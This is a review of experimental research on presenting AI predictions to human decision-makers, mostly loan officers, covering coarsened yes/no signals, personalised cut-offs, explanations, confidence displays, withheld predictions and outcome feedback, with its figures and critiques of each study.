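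Those who chose the yes-or-no message were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus to get it, far more than it was worth. The 50% cut-off had raised accuracy by six points over working unaided, which is worth 0.6 cents per decision, and even following the model perfectly would have added only 1.4 cents. People who chose the percentage would have paid 2.5 cents for it but 3.1 cents for the message they had turned down. These figures suggest that many participants either misjudged the value of the help or found the payment question confusing, which makes the results poor evidence of how much lenders' staff would value such a display.

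Many participants chose cut-offs above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to the habit of looking for clearly good applicants. High cut-offs would also make sense for people whose employers lose much more on a default than they gain from a repaid loan.

### Differences by gender and experience

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that men benefited almost four times as much as women from the 50% cut-off, and that less experienced specialists gained more than experienced ones. The difference between men and women depends heavily on the method. The adjusted figures below account for differences between applications, while the simple figures compare average accuracy and leave out about a fifth of the decisions made with the model's help.

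| Group | Gain over no model, adjusted | Gain over no model, simple | Gain over percentage, adjusted | Gain over percentage, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.5 | 9.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Women | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Less experienced | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| More experienced | 3.7 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

Compared with working unaided, men gained more than women from either method, and the adjusted difference is statistically significant. But when a cut-off is compared with a percentage, the simple averages are better for women. The differences by experience are not significant, and the difference in gains over working unaided also reverses.

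Dreyfuss and Hoong also say that less experienced specialists were eight percentage points less accurate without the model, but the two groups' simple average accuracies are only 1.1 points apart, at 67.4% and 68.5%. The eight points seem to come from the constant terms in the adjusted regressions, which describe a single reference application rather than the average one. This evidence does not justify giving different displays to men and women, or to new and experienced staff.

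### A different cut-off for each person

Specialists differed widely in how they used the same display, so Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated what would happen if each had a personal cut-off. They fitted a statistical model of each person's decisions. Because each specialist made only ten decisions with each display, the model also used data from similar participants. Dreyfuss and Hoong then simulated how each person would judge 1,000 other applications with each cut-off.

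In the simulation, 55% of specialists did best with a 50% cut-off, 30% with 70% and 15% with 30%. Giving everyone their best cut-off raised predicted accuracy by 2.5 points over using 50% for all. A higher cut-off makes sense for someone who trusts the model very little, because only a strong "yes" would change that person's decision. But the 2.5-point gain is a forecast about simulated decisions, and it depends on whether ten choices per display are enough to show a person's habits.

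Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to test this forecast with 200 to 300 loan specialists. The first stage would repeat the comparison of five displays. In the second, half the participants would get personal cut-offs, a quarter the universal 50% cut-off, and a quarter whichever display had done best or second best on average. The trial was due to end in June 2025. The registry entry, last updated in May 2025, lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

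The original paper has continued to change. Ruru Hoong's MIT Sloan faculty profile lists a September 2025 version. The more recent abstract on Dreyfuss's website repeats the first experiment's main result but no longer mentions personal cut-offs. Until the second experiment's results appear, the case for those cut-offs rests on the simulation.

### The specialists had nothing to add

With every display in the experiment, the specialists made fewer correct decisions than the model would have made alone. Those who saw the 50% message were correct 73.8% of the time because they sometimes overruled it, and following it every time would have made them correct 82% of the time. The experiment therefore measures how well a display gets people to follow a better-informed model, not how well it helps them contribute their own knowledge.

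The difference matters because a message that suppresses bad objections can also suppress good ones. Suppose the officer from the first example again has odds of 1:2 and the model gives 55%, but her doubts now come from a phone call in which the applicant mentioned that his employer was about to close. The model doesn't have that information, so her impression is separate evidence. The right answer is therefore 38%, and she should deny the loan. She does so if she sees the percentage, but if she sees "above 50%", she arrives at 60% and approves it.

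Replacing the percentage with a yes or no also removes information that staff need for other tasks. An officer who sees only "above 50%" can't set an interest rate to match the risk. The message is more honest than showing 94% for an applicant whose forecast is 80%, since it is true and the officer knows that the exact percentage has been left out. But it works by grouping borderline applicants with stronger ones, which makes the borderline ones look stronger than they are. An officer who has to explain a decision to a customer may not know that the case was borderline.

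Dreyfuss and Hoong accept that following the model was the best policy in their setting, but they argue that lenders often can't take the person out of the decision. US lenders already process credit card and car loan applications with little human involvement, but mortgages usually need someone to check documents and make the final decision. Lenders remain liable for loans that break Fannie Mae's rules, even if its software recommended approval. They also face lawsuits under US laws against discrimination in housing and credit, and a decision by an opaque model is hard to defend in court. Wells Fargo, facing a class action over its scoring system, argued that it used the score only to sort applications and send riskier ones to more experienced staff.

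These are good reasons to keep a person in the process, but they don't all support this display. If the law requires a human decision so that someone can catch the model's mistakes, a display that makes staff agree with the model more often could lead them to miss more of those mistakes. And if a lender needs a reason it can defend, "the score was above 50" is a weak one. The argument for the display is strongest where a person has to sign off on the decision but rarely knows anything the model doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have their own information, such as interviews that the model can't access.

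### The opposite result in fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the same design problem and concluded that people should see the exact probability. They recruited members of the US public on Prolific to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o model supplied a calibrated probability for each statement. Participants could also search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

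In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the exact probability. Agarwal and colleagues used these 45,030 answers to plot how often people were right at each displayed probability. The curve was high at the ends and low in the middle. People were right about 73% of the time when they saw 24%, 62% when they saw 50% and 79% when they saw 81%.

With a curve of this shape, grouping scores together reduces accuracy. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 24% and half 81%. If people see these figures, they are right about 76% of the time on average. If the software merges the two groups and shows everyone the average, about 52%, accuracy drops to roughly 62%. The loss is smaller when the merged scores are closer together, but merging never improves accuracy if the curve bends upwards throughout.

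For cases where a person must decide, the curve predicted 73.5% correct answers with the exact probability, 73.2% with a three-level display similar to a traffic light, and 67.3% with no AI. The three-level display replaced each probability with the average for its level, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. A second stage with new participants tested these three policies and two others that let the AI decide some cases alone. All five results came within 1.6 points of the predictions. The three-level display did about as well as the exact probability, so showing less detail here made little difference to accuracy and did not improve it.

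These participants also underweighted the model. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. So underweighting alone doesn't make coarsening useful.

The two studies differ in what they assume about that information. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability that a message conveys, so "above 50%, and 75% on average" should have the same effect on accuracy as an exact "75%". The assumption is reasonable if people and the model mostly use different information, and in the fact-checking experiment people's unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the model's predictions.

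The assumption fails when a person and the model share evidence, because a loan officer then tends to like the applicants whom the model scores highly. A group that scores anywhere above 50% therefore includes some applicants she dislikes and others she likes a great deal, and her decisions about them needn't match her decisions about applicants who all score exactly 75%. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for shared evidence, but it assumes that people respond to higher scores in the right direction, which Agarwal and colleagues don't require.

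The loan and fact-checking results can be reconciled. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a yes-or-no signal would be the best display if the only aim were to make people follow the AI. In the loan experiment, following the model was the same as deciding accurately, but in fact-checking people could look things up and sometimes do better than the AI. When the model gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

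This advantage may not last as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy still gave people some of the statements, though far fewer, but it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Lending may be different. A better model can judge more Wikipedia facts correctly, but whether a borrower repays also depends on things that haven't happened yet, and the loan officer may notice some of the warning signs before the AI has any record of them.

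Wording could also account for part of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues expressed every signal as a percentage so that people would respond only to the probability. The loan specialists' messages began with "Yes" or "No", which sounds like advice. In Kentucky, judges changed their bail decisions when a recommendation appeared alongside a risk level they could already see. The loan specialists may likewise have reacted to the "Yes" as well as to the grouping of scores. Messages based on the 30% and 70% cut-offs used the same words and didn't improve accuracy, but wording could still have had an effect, because those messages gave the wrong advice about many borderline applicants. Testing a display that reads "Yes, this applicant's score is 55, which is above 50" would separate the two explanations. If it worked as well as the shorter message, a lender could get the same benefit while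 still showing the score.

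## What is shown beside the prediction: expected returns, stated accuracy and explanations

A lender can also keep the prediction unchanged and show other information beside it, such as the expected profit, how often the model has been right, or the reasons for its recommendation. Several research groups have tested such additions in laboratory loan tasks, in which members of the public played the lender and a model recommended approving or denying each loan. The additions often made people follow the model more, but none significantly raised the overall share of correct decisions, and one lowered it.

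How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of whether the information shown beside its predictions helps them. Someone who follows 80% of correct recommendations and 80% of wrong ones can't tell them apart. Information that raises both figures equally helps if the model is nearly always right and hurts if it is often wrong. It helps people spot errors only if it widens the gap between the two figures.

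### Expected returns

The expected return on a loan is the quantity p × g − (1 − p) × l from the threshold calculation. An officer who sees the expected return instead of a plain percentage doesn't have to know the decision threshold or do the arithmetic.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) ran a pilot with 121 people from Prolific. They trained a model on Lending Club loans and gave participants six facts about each borrower. Everyone saw a recommendation to lend or not to lend. One group also saw the expected return of each option in dollars, and another also saw how much weight the model generally gave each of the six facts. After three practice loans with feedback, participants judged 12 loans and earned 4 cents for each correct decision. The recommendation was wrong for four of the 12.

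| Shown with the recommendation | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.8% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Expected returns | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |
| Weights of the six facts | 81.6% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

People who saw expected returns followed wrong advice about nine points more often than people who saw only the recommendation, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Most of the extra agreement came on advice not to lend. Participants followed 81% of those recommendations when they saw a negative expected return, compared with 71% when they saw only the recommendation and 68% when they saw the weights (p = 0.08). Jakubik and colleagues had predicted this from prospect theory, which holds that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. However, the 81% covers both correct and wrong advice, so it doesn't establish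 that the extra errors were mainly refusals to lend.

Overall performance stayed the same because participants gained four percentage points on the eight loans with correct advice but lost nine on the four with wrong advice. This balance depends on how often the advice was wrong, which the researchers set at one in three. In their own evaluation, their model was right about 85% of the time. At that rate, the same changes would have added about two correct decisions per hundred. The pilot is therefore weak evidence against showing expected returns, even if its differences are real.

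No group in the pilot saw the repayment probability, so it also lacks the comparison a lender would most want. Jakubik and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched an estimate of which option paid better, rather than what the borrower did. They planned a larger main study to test the patterns properly.

### Stated accuracy

Telling staff how often the model is right might help them decide how far to follow it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people from Prolific. For each of ten applications, participants read twelve facts, made a decision, saw the system's recommendation and decided again. Of these participants, 87 saw the recommendation with no accuracy figure, and 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the same figure with an analogy comparing the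 system's reliability to that of the five-day weather forecast or the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or to the punctuality of French trains.

Adding the system's stated accuracy or an analogy did not significantly change how far people followed the system. Participants were right 54% of the time with the recommendation alone, 55% with the stated accuracy and 48% with an analogy. The drop with an analogy was statistically significant. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so always following it would have been more accurate than any group's average.

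Across the groups, the reported agreement and errors imply that people followed about 65% of the correct recommendations and 79% of the wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately included many loans whose outcome was hard to predict from the file. In an earlier trial, 20 people working without advice were right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Wrong advice therefore often matched what participants already thought, and much of the 79% is agreement that the system did not cause.

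A single accuracy figure is the same for every application, so it can change how much people follow the system in general but doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. A figure of 75% may also be close to what people already assume. In a speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, people agreed with a system about 75% of the time when they knew nothing about its accuracy. Telling them it was 60% or 70% accurate made no difference, and telling them it was 90% or 95% accurate raised agreement only to about 80%.

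People's opinions of whatever the system was compared with affected how they saw the system. One participant thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and so distrusted the system, and another didn't know how punctual French trains were. People who knew the subject of the analogy well felt that they understood the system better, but this didn't significantly change how much they relied on it. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three kinds of analogy, but the analogies were again not enough to make people rely on the system appropriately.

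He and colleagues suspect that people follow the system too little because they overrate their own ability, but they leave testing this to later work. Agarwal and colleagues came to a similar view of the participants in their fact-checking experiment.

### Confidence in a single prediction, and four kinds of explanation

Unlike overall accuracy, the model's confidence varies from one application to the next, so it could point to likely errors. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested confidence figures and explanations with 288 people from Prolific. Participants practised on eight loans with feedback and then judged eight more without it. One group worked without the model. The other five saw its recommendation, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and its accuracy of 83% on test data, and four of these groups also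 saw an explanation:

- three similar past applications, with the model's prediction for each
- a bar chart of how far each fact about the applicant had pushed the prediction up or down
- an if-then rule that the application satisfied
- three altered versions of the application that would have reversed the prediction, known as counterfactual explanations.

People followed confident recommendations more often and found those decisions easier. The table averages the figures for the eight loans across the different displays.

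| Model's confidence | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 79% |
| Low | 57% | 72% |

The choice of loans made the confidence score misleading for participants who sensibly put more trust in confident recommendations. Two of the four high-confidence recommendations were wrong, compared with one of the four low-confidence ones. The experiment provides good evidence that people respond strongly to confidence, but little evidence of what they would do with a score that separated right predictions from wrong ones. The score also wasn't a probability, so a confidence of 40 didn't mean a 40% chance of being right.

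Cau and Spano expected the bar chart to produce the most accurate decisions. They set a significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and neither the bar chart (p = 0.035) nor the counterfactual explanations (p = 0.015) met it.

A further, exploratory analysis suggests that counterfactual explanations helped people catch more of the model's mistakes, though this benefit may not be real. Cau and Spano conclude instead that the explanations encouraged people to follow the model when it was right. But if their regression is read in the usual way, the explanations raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong, and by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. A rise of 0.87 would take someone who rejects 20% of wrong recommendations to about 37%.

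That would make counterfactuals the exception among the explanations in these loan tasks. But the estimate comes from three wrong recommendations and one group of participants, and the researchers looked at several such effects. Participants also rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the bar chart, so how clear people find an explanation may not reliably indicate whether it helps them.

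Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, or how much someone tends to enjoy effortful thinking. Among the 192 people who saw explanations, those who scored above the median were no more accurate than the rest and didn't find the task any easier.

### An assistant that answers questions

Different kinds of explanation answer different questions, so a fixed display may not include the one a loan officer needs. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people could ask for the explanations they wanted. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loans, before and after seeing a recommendation for each one, and seven of the ten recommendations were correct.

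One group saw only the recommendation. A second could open five kinds of explanation from a dashboard. Two others got the same explanations through a scripted chat with buttons, and in one of them the chat steered people towards the facts they had named as most important to their decision. The last group typed questions to an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is far behind current ones. The assistant chose a suitable explanation and put it into words.

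The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the researchers' reported agreement and accuracy, and rounding could put them off by a point or two.

| Display | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 76% | 70% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with steering | 85% | 85% | 64% |
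| GPT-4 assistant | 87% | 93% | 63% |

Every form of explanation significantly raised agreement with the model, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. People who saw only the recommendation were slightly more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong. Those who also had explanations followed right and wrong advice about equally often, except for users of the GPT-4 assistant, who followed wrong advice more often.

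Participants' first answers help to separate the influence of the advice from agreement that already existed. When participants whose first answer was right then saw wrong advice, those without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the GPT-4 assistant. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so these averages rest on few cases, but the differences are large and statistically significant.

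Explanations helped some people abandon a wrong first answer. When the advice was right, participants switched to it 35% of the time without explanations, 60% with the basic scripted chat and 48% with the GPT-4 assistant. The GPT-4 rate was not significantly different from the rate without explanations.

Haste does not explain the extra agreement. People with the GPT-4 assistant spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only the recommendation, but the two groups decided about equally well.

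### Why a fluent explanation can persuade without informing

He et al. think the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands something in more detail than one does. Users of the GPT-4 assistant were indeed the worst at naming the facts that most affected the model's predictions. But the researchers didn't measure the illusion directly, and these users reported slightly less trust in the system than other people who had explanations. Something other than a feeling of understanding may have led them to give up correct answers.

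Bayes' rule suggests a simpler account. Suppose a model is right on 70% of loans, and a reader finds its explanations convincing for 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation is then no evidence that a recommendation is right. The chance remains 70%, so a reader who feels surer after reading the explanation is mistaken.

Now suppose only 45% of explanations for wrong recommendations are convincing. A convincing explanation then doubles the odds that the recommendation is right to 14:3, or 82%. An unconvincing one lowers the chance to about 30%, which is a good reason to override the model. An explanation helps people spot errors only if it tends to be less convincing when the model is wrong.

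Many explanations of loan predictions don't help a reader tell whether the prediction is right. If the model gives great weight to an applicant's credit history, a bar chart will show that weight accurately whether the borrower goes on to repay or to default, and a language model can describe it equally smoothly in both cases. Better writing may even remove awkwardness that would have made a reader pause. A counterfactual explanation is more likely to expose a fault, for example by showing that the model would reverse its decision after a change that no lender would care about. Green and Chen's loan experiment is a partial exception, since only the group given explanations followed the model more closely where it was more accurate.

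Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found more direct evidence that explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy. They gave 27 students puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. The students answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after students saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, didn't rise after they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

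### Probabilities against explanations, outside lending

Cohen and colleagues then compared explanations with predicted probabilities in two larger experiments, one with 100 students solving the visual puzzles and one with 80 students answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Twenty students saw each display, and each answered ten questions, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. Recovery in the table means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one. This is harder than in a loan task, where rejecting wrong advice leaves only the right decision.

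| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
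| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from more than twice as many errors as people who read explanations. That fits the loan results, but the differences in recovery between displays were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The probabilities and the explanations also came from different AI models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to notice than the other's.

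The LSAT experiment gave the opposite result, and its differences in recovery were significant. People who read explanations by a language model followed more correct advice and recovered from more wrong advice. They were the only group in the experiment to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy.

Two differences between the tasks help explain this. The text of an LSAT question contains everything needed to find the answer, so a reader can check an argument against it. In the visual task, the reader has to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions, which is laborious. The probabilities also differed in quality. In the visual task the model often spread them over several options, which suggested doubt, but on the LSAT the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues note that their experiments changed the task, the models and the explanations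 together, so they can't isolate any one cause.

The LSAT explanations were probably useful because people could check the answers using the questions themselves. A loan officer can check whether an explanation matches the application, but not whether the prediction is right, because the borrower hasn't yet repaid or defaulted. A calibrated repayment probability at least indicates how often similar borrowers repay. None of the loan experiments in this section compared a calibrated probability with an explanation, so the case for preferring the probability in lending is indirect.

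### Flagging uncertain predictions

A lender can also treat uncertain predictions differently from the rest, either showing them with a warning or hiding them and asking the officer to decide alone. The yellow light at the German banks described earlier is close to the second approach, because a file with a yellow light goes to an analyst without a clear recommendation.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare the two approaches under UK law, with consumer credit as one of their cases. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

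H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the repayment probability. Entropy is 0 when the prediction is certain (p is 0% or 100%) and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. The lender sets an entropy threshold and flags or hides any prediction above it.

This measure suits a lender whose decision threshold is 50%, but it picks out the wrong applicants when the threshold is 83%, as in the earlier examples. A lender that flagged every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.9 would flag applicants with repayment probabilities from about 32% to 68%, all of whom it would reject anyway. It would not flag an applicant at 83%, where the entropy is only 0.66, even though a second look could easily change that decision. It would be better to flag applicants whose probabilities are close to the lender's own threshold.

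The legal argument starts from evidence that predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with little lending history in the data. If the lender hides uncertain predictions, more applicants from these groups go to manual review. They then wait longer than equally creditworthy applicants from other groups, and their outcomes depend more on which officer they get. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

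Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but Sargeant and colleagues argue that the lender would struggle to show that it needs to hide predictions to do so, because it could instead recalibrate the model, set different uncertainty thresholds for different groups, or show the prediction with a warning. They consider a warning easier to defend because every applicant goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction.

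The analysis doesn't claim that warnings lead to better decisions. Its main concern is that an officer might see a favourable prediction with a warning and treat the warning as a reason to refuse the loan. If that happens more often to applicants from protected groups, the warning harms the people it was supposed to protect. Because the analysis uses a hypothetical lender, it can't show whether officers behave this way.

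### Withholding uncertain predictions

Developers often use simulations to judge the benefit of hiding predictions. They take the decisions people made without AI and assume that people would decide the same way after learning that the AI had withheld its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

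Each clinician reviewed nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They reviewed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the model's prediction for every condition. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were probably wrong.

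The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up 11% of those withheld. No lender or hospital could identify errors this well in practice, so withholding had an unusually good chance of working in this experiment.

For the conditions where the model's prediction was wrong or withheld, clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who saw the message were significantly more likely than those working without AI to leave a patient's condition untreated. The increase was concentrated among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

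The simulation assumption therefore failed, even though these clinicians had first had to confirm that they understood a message saying the model might or might not have classed the patient as having the condition. They may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, particularly when the model gave a clear prediction for another condition on the same screen.

Jabbour and colleagues note that a missed treatment may do these patients more harm than an unnecessary one, so higher overall accuracy could still leave patients worse off. For a lender, the cost of a missing prediction depends on how officers interpret it. They will turn away sound borrowers if they take it as a bad sign, and approve more loans that default if they take it to mean there is no warning.

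## Showing whether the loan was repaid

A lender can also tell officers whether each borrower repaid, which might help them learn how much to rely on a model. In experiments, this outcome feedback changes how much people rely on a model. It raised reliance on average in the largest comparison, but people also react strongly to single outcomes that carry little information. Lenders also face two problems that most experiments leave out. Outcomes take months or years to arrive, and lenders never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

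The loan experiments described so far don't establish whether showing people the outcome helps. Green and Chen found that immediate feedback made estimates worse, while Nizri and colleagues showed outcomes to everyone and so had no comparison group. The best evidence on feedback comes from other tasks.

### Outcomes compared with explanations

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations of the model. Its 1,511 participants, 800 from Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific, read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples without AI help, the first two for practice. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's percentage for each, and could revise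 their estimates.

The study randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. Two groups saw no explanation, two saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the model's predictions overall, and two saw a chart for the particular couple. One group in each pair also learned, after every revised estimate, whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by weight of advice. They left out cases where the participant's first estimate was within 15 points of the AI's, because the slider moved in five-point steps, which made small revisions difficult. They measured error as the distance between the participant's final estimate and the outcome, counted as 0% or 100%. The effects in the table are in standard deviations and are the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals.

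| Added to the AI's percentage | Reliance, Mechanical Turk | Reliance, Prolific | Error, Mechanical Turk | Error, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of each couple | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| General explanation | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Explanation for this couple | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback raised reliance significantly in both samples. Only one of the four effects of explanations on reliance was significant, and the effect of explanations depended on which cases the researchers left out. Feedback reduced error significantly on Mechanical Turk but not on Prolific. Combining feedback with an explanation brought no detectable extra benefit.

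The AI's percentages may also have been poorly calibrated. About 18% of the couples in the full dataset wanted a second date, but the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of couples who did and didn't. Unless they corrected for this, its estimates would have been too high for couples in general. Participants who saw outcomes could have noticed such a problem, which a chart of the model's reasons would not have revealed.

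### Why more reliance brought little extra accuracy

Ahn and colleagues report that extreme reactions were more common with feedback. The share of estimates that went past the AI's figure rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. For example, if someone starts at 50% and the AI's figure is 70%, a final estimate of 90% goes past it (a weight of advice of 2), and a final estimate of 40% moves away from it (a weight of −0.5). The researchers conclude that both reactions reduced accuracy.

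Their data support this for moving away from the AI's figure, but for going past it, the conclusion depends on how error is measured. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of a second date. Entering 70% gives an average absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, while entering 100% gives 0.30, so exaggerating lowers the measured error. In the researchers' analysis, accuracy kept improving until the weight of advice reached about 2. The bonus, however, was based on squared error, under which 70% was the better answer. Feedback may have taught people to give answers that resembled outcomes, as it seems to have done in Green and Chen's experiment.

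The researchers also looked at how one couple's outcome affected the next decision. Among people who saw outcomes, those who followed the AI more closely on one couple tended to follow it more closely on the next, by 0.12 standard deviations. Ahn and colleagues interpret this as trust growing over time, but the result shows only that people relied on the AI to a similar degree in consecutive decisions. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, people relied on it less for the next couple, with an estimated effect of −0.19. Neither effect appeared among people who saw no outcomes, who could not know when the AI had made their estimates worse.

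A loan officer could go through the same sequence. She puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, sees the model's 85%, settles on 80% and approves the loan. The borrower defaults. Her first estimate was closer to the outcome than the model's, so she gives the model less weight on the next application. But if 85% was an accurate forecast, about 15 of every 100 such loans will default, and each time the forecast will seem misleading.

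After the AI had hurt someone, their error on the next couple was also larger, by 0.38 standard deviations. Feedback may not explain all of that increase, because people without feedback showed a rise of 0.11 that narrowly missed significance. The researchers had not specified any of this analysis in advance.

### Following or rejecting advice, round after round

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Mainz, followed people through many more decisions as they played rock-paper-scissors. In the main part, 88 players received advice from an algorithm trained to spot patterns in people's choices, while their human opponents had no help. In each of 50 rounds, a player made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and either kept the choice or switched. The player then saw immediately how both the original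 choice and the recommendation would have done.

Players rejected half of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice, and they did no better than their opponents. The table shows the share who rejected such advice in the next round, broken down by what they had just done and how it had turned out.

| Previous decision | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed contradicting advice | 15.5% | 27.5% | 37.1% |
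| Rejected contradicting advice | 79.0% | 79.4% | 58.0% |

People who had followed the algorithm were less likely to follow it again after a draw than after a win, and less likely still after a loss. People who had rejected it were just as likely to reject it again after a draw as after a win, and only a loss changed their behaviour much. Part of the difference between the rows comes from lasting differences between players, but the asymmetry remained when the researchers compared each player's rounds with one another. Gill and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as self-serving, with players holding the algorithm to a stricter standard than themselves.

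Players who rejected advice less often than the median player beat their opponents, while those who rejected it more often lost. The gap in rejection rates between the two groups widened during the game, despite fifty rounds of feedback.

This isn't strong evidence of stubbornness, because the algorithm's advantage was hard to see. Always following it would have raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, that adds about 0.09 points per round. Luck alone moves a player's average score over 50 rounds by about 0.11 points in either direction.

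### Algorithm aversion and how it has held up

The idea that people abandon a model after seeing it fail comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies with 2,367 participants, people forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first saw a series of forecasts from a statistical model alongside the true answers. In four of the studies, participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. In the fifth, they chose between the model's forecasts and someone else's.

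The model forecast better than the human in every study, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. This was true even of most groups that had watched it beat the human forecaster. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people with no experience of it and 2.49 among those who had seen its forecasts. Seeing a person's larger errors did not consistently reduce confidence in that person.

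The payment rule in that study made the model look worse than it was. A forecast earned a dollar only if it came within five percentiles of the student's true rank. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 out of $10, and people's own forecasts would have earned $1.38. Someone who watched 15 of the model's forecasts would have seen about 12 miss. The choice was also all or nothing, so participants couldn't give the model partial weight, which they could do in the speed-dating task. However, the aversion also appeared in the airline task, where people's forecasts had nearly twice the model's error.

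Later work supports a narrower claim. Gill and colleagues cite two experiments, by Prahl and Van Swol and by Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, in which bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on a human. They also cite six studies in which people relied more on an algorithm after seeing it do well. In their own study, players who saw the algorithm make early mistakes tended to reject its advice more often later, and those who saw early successes tended to reject it less often.

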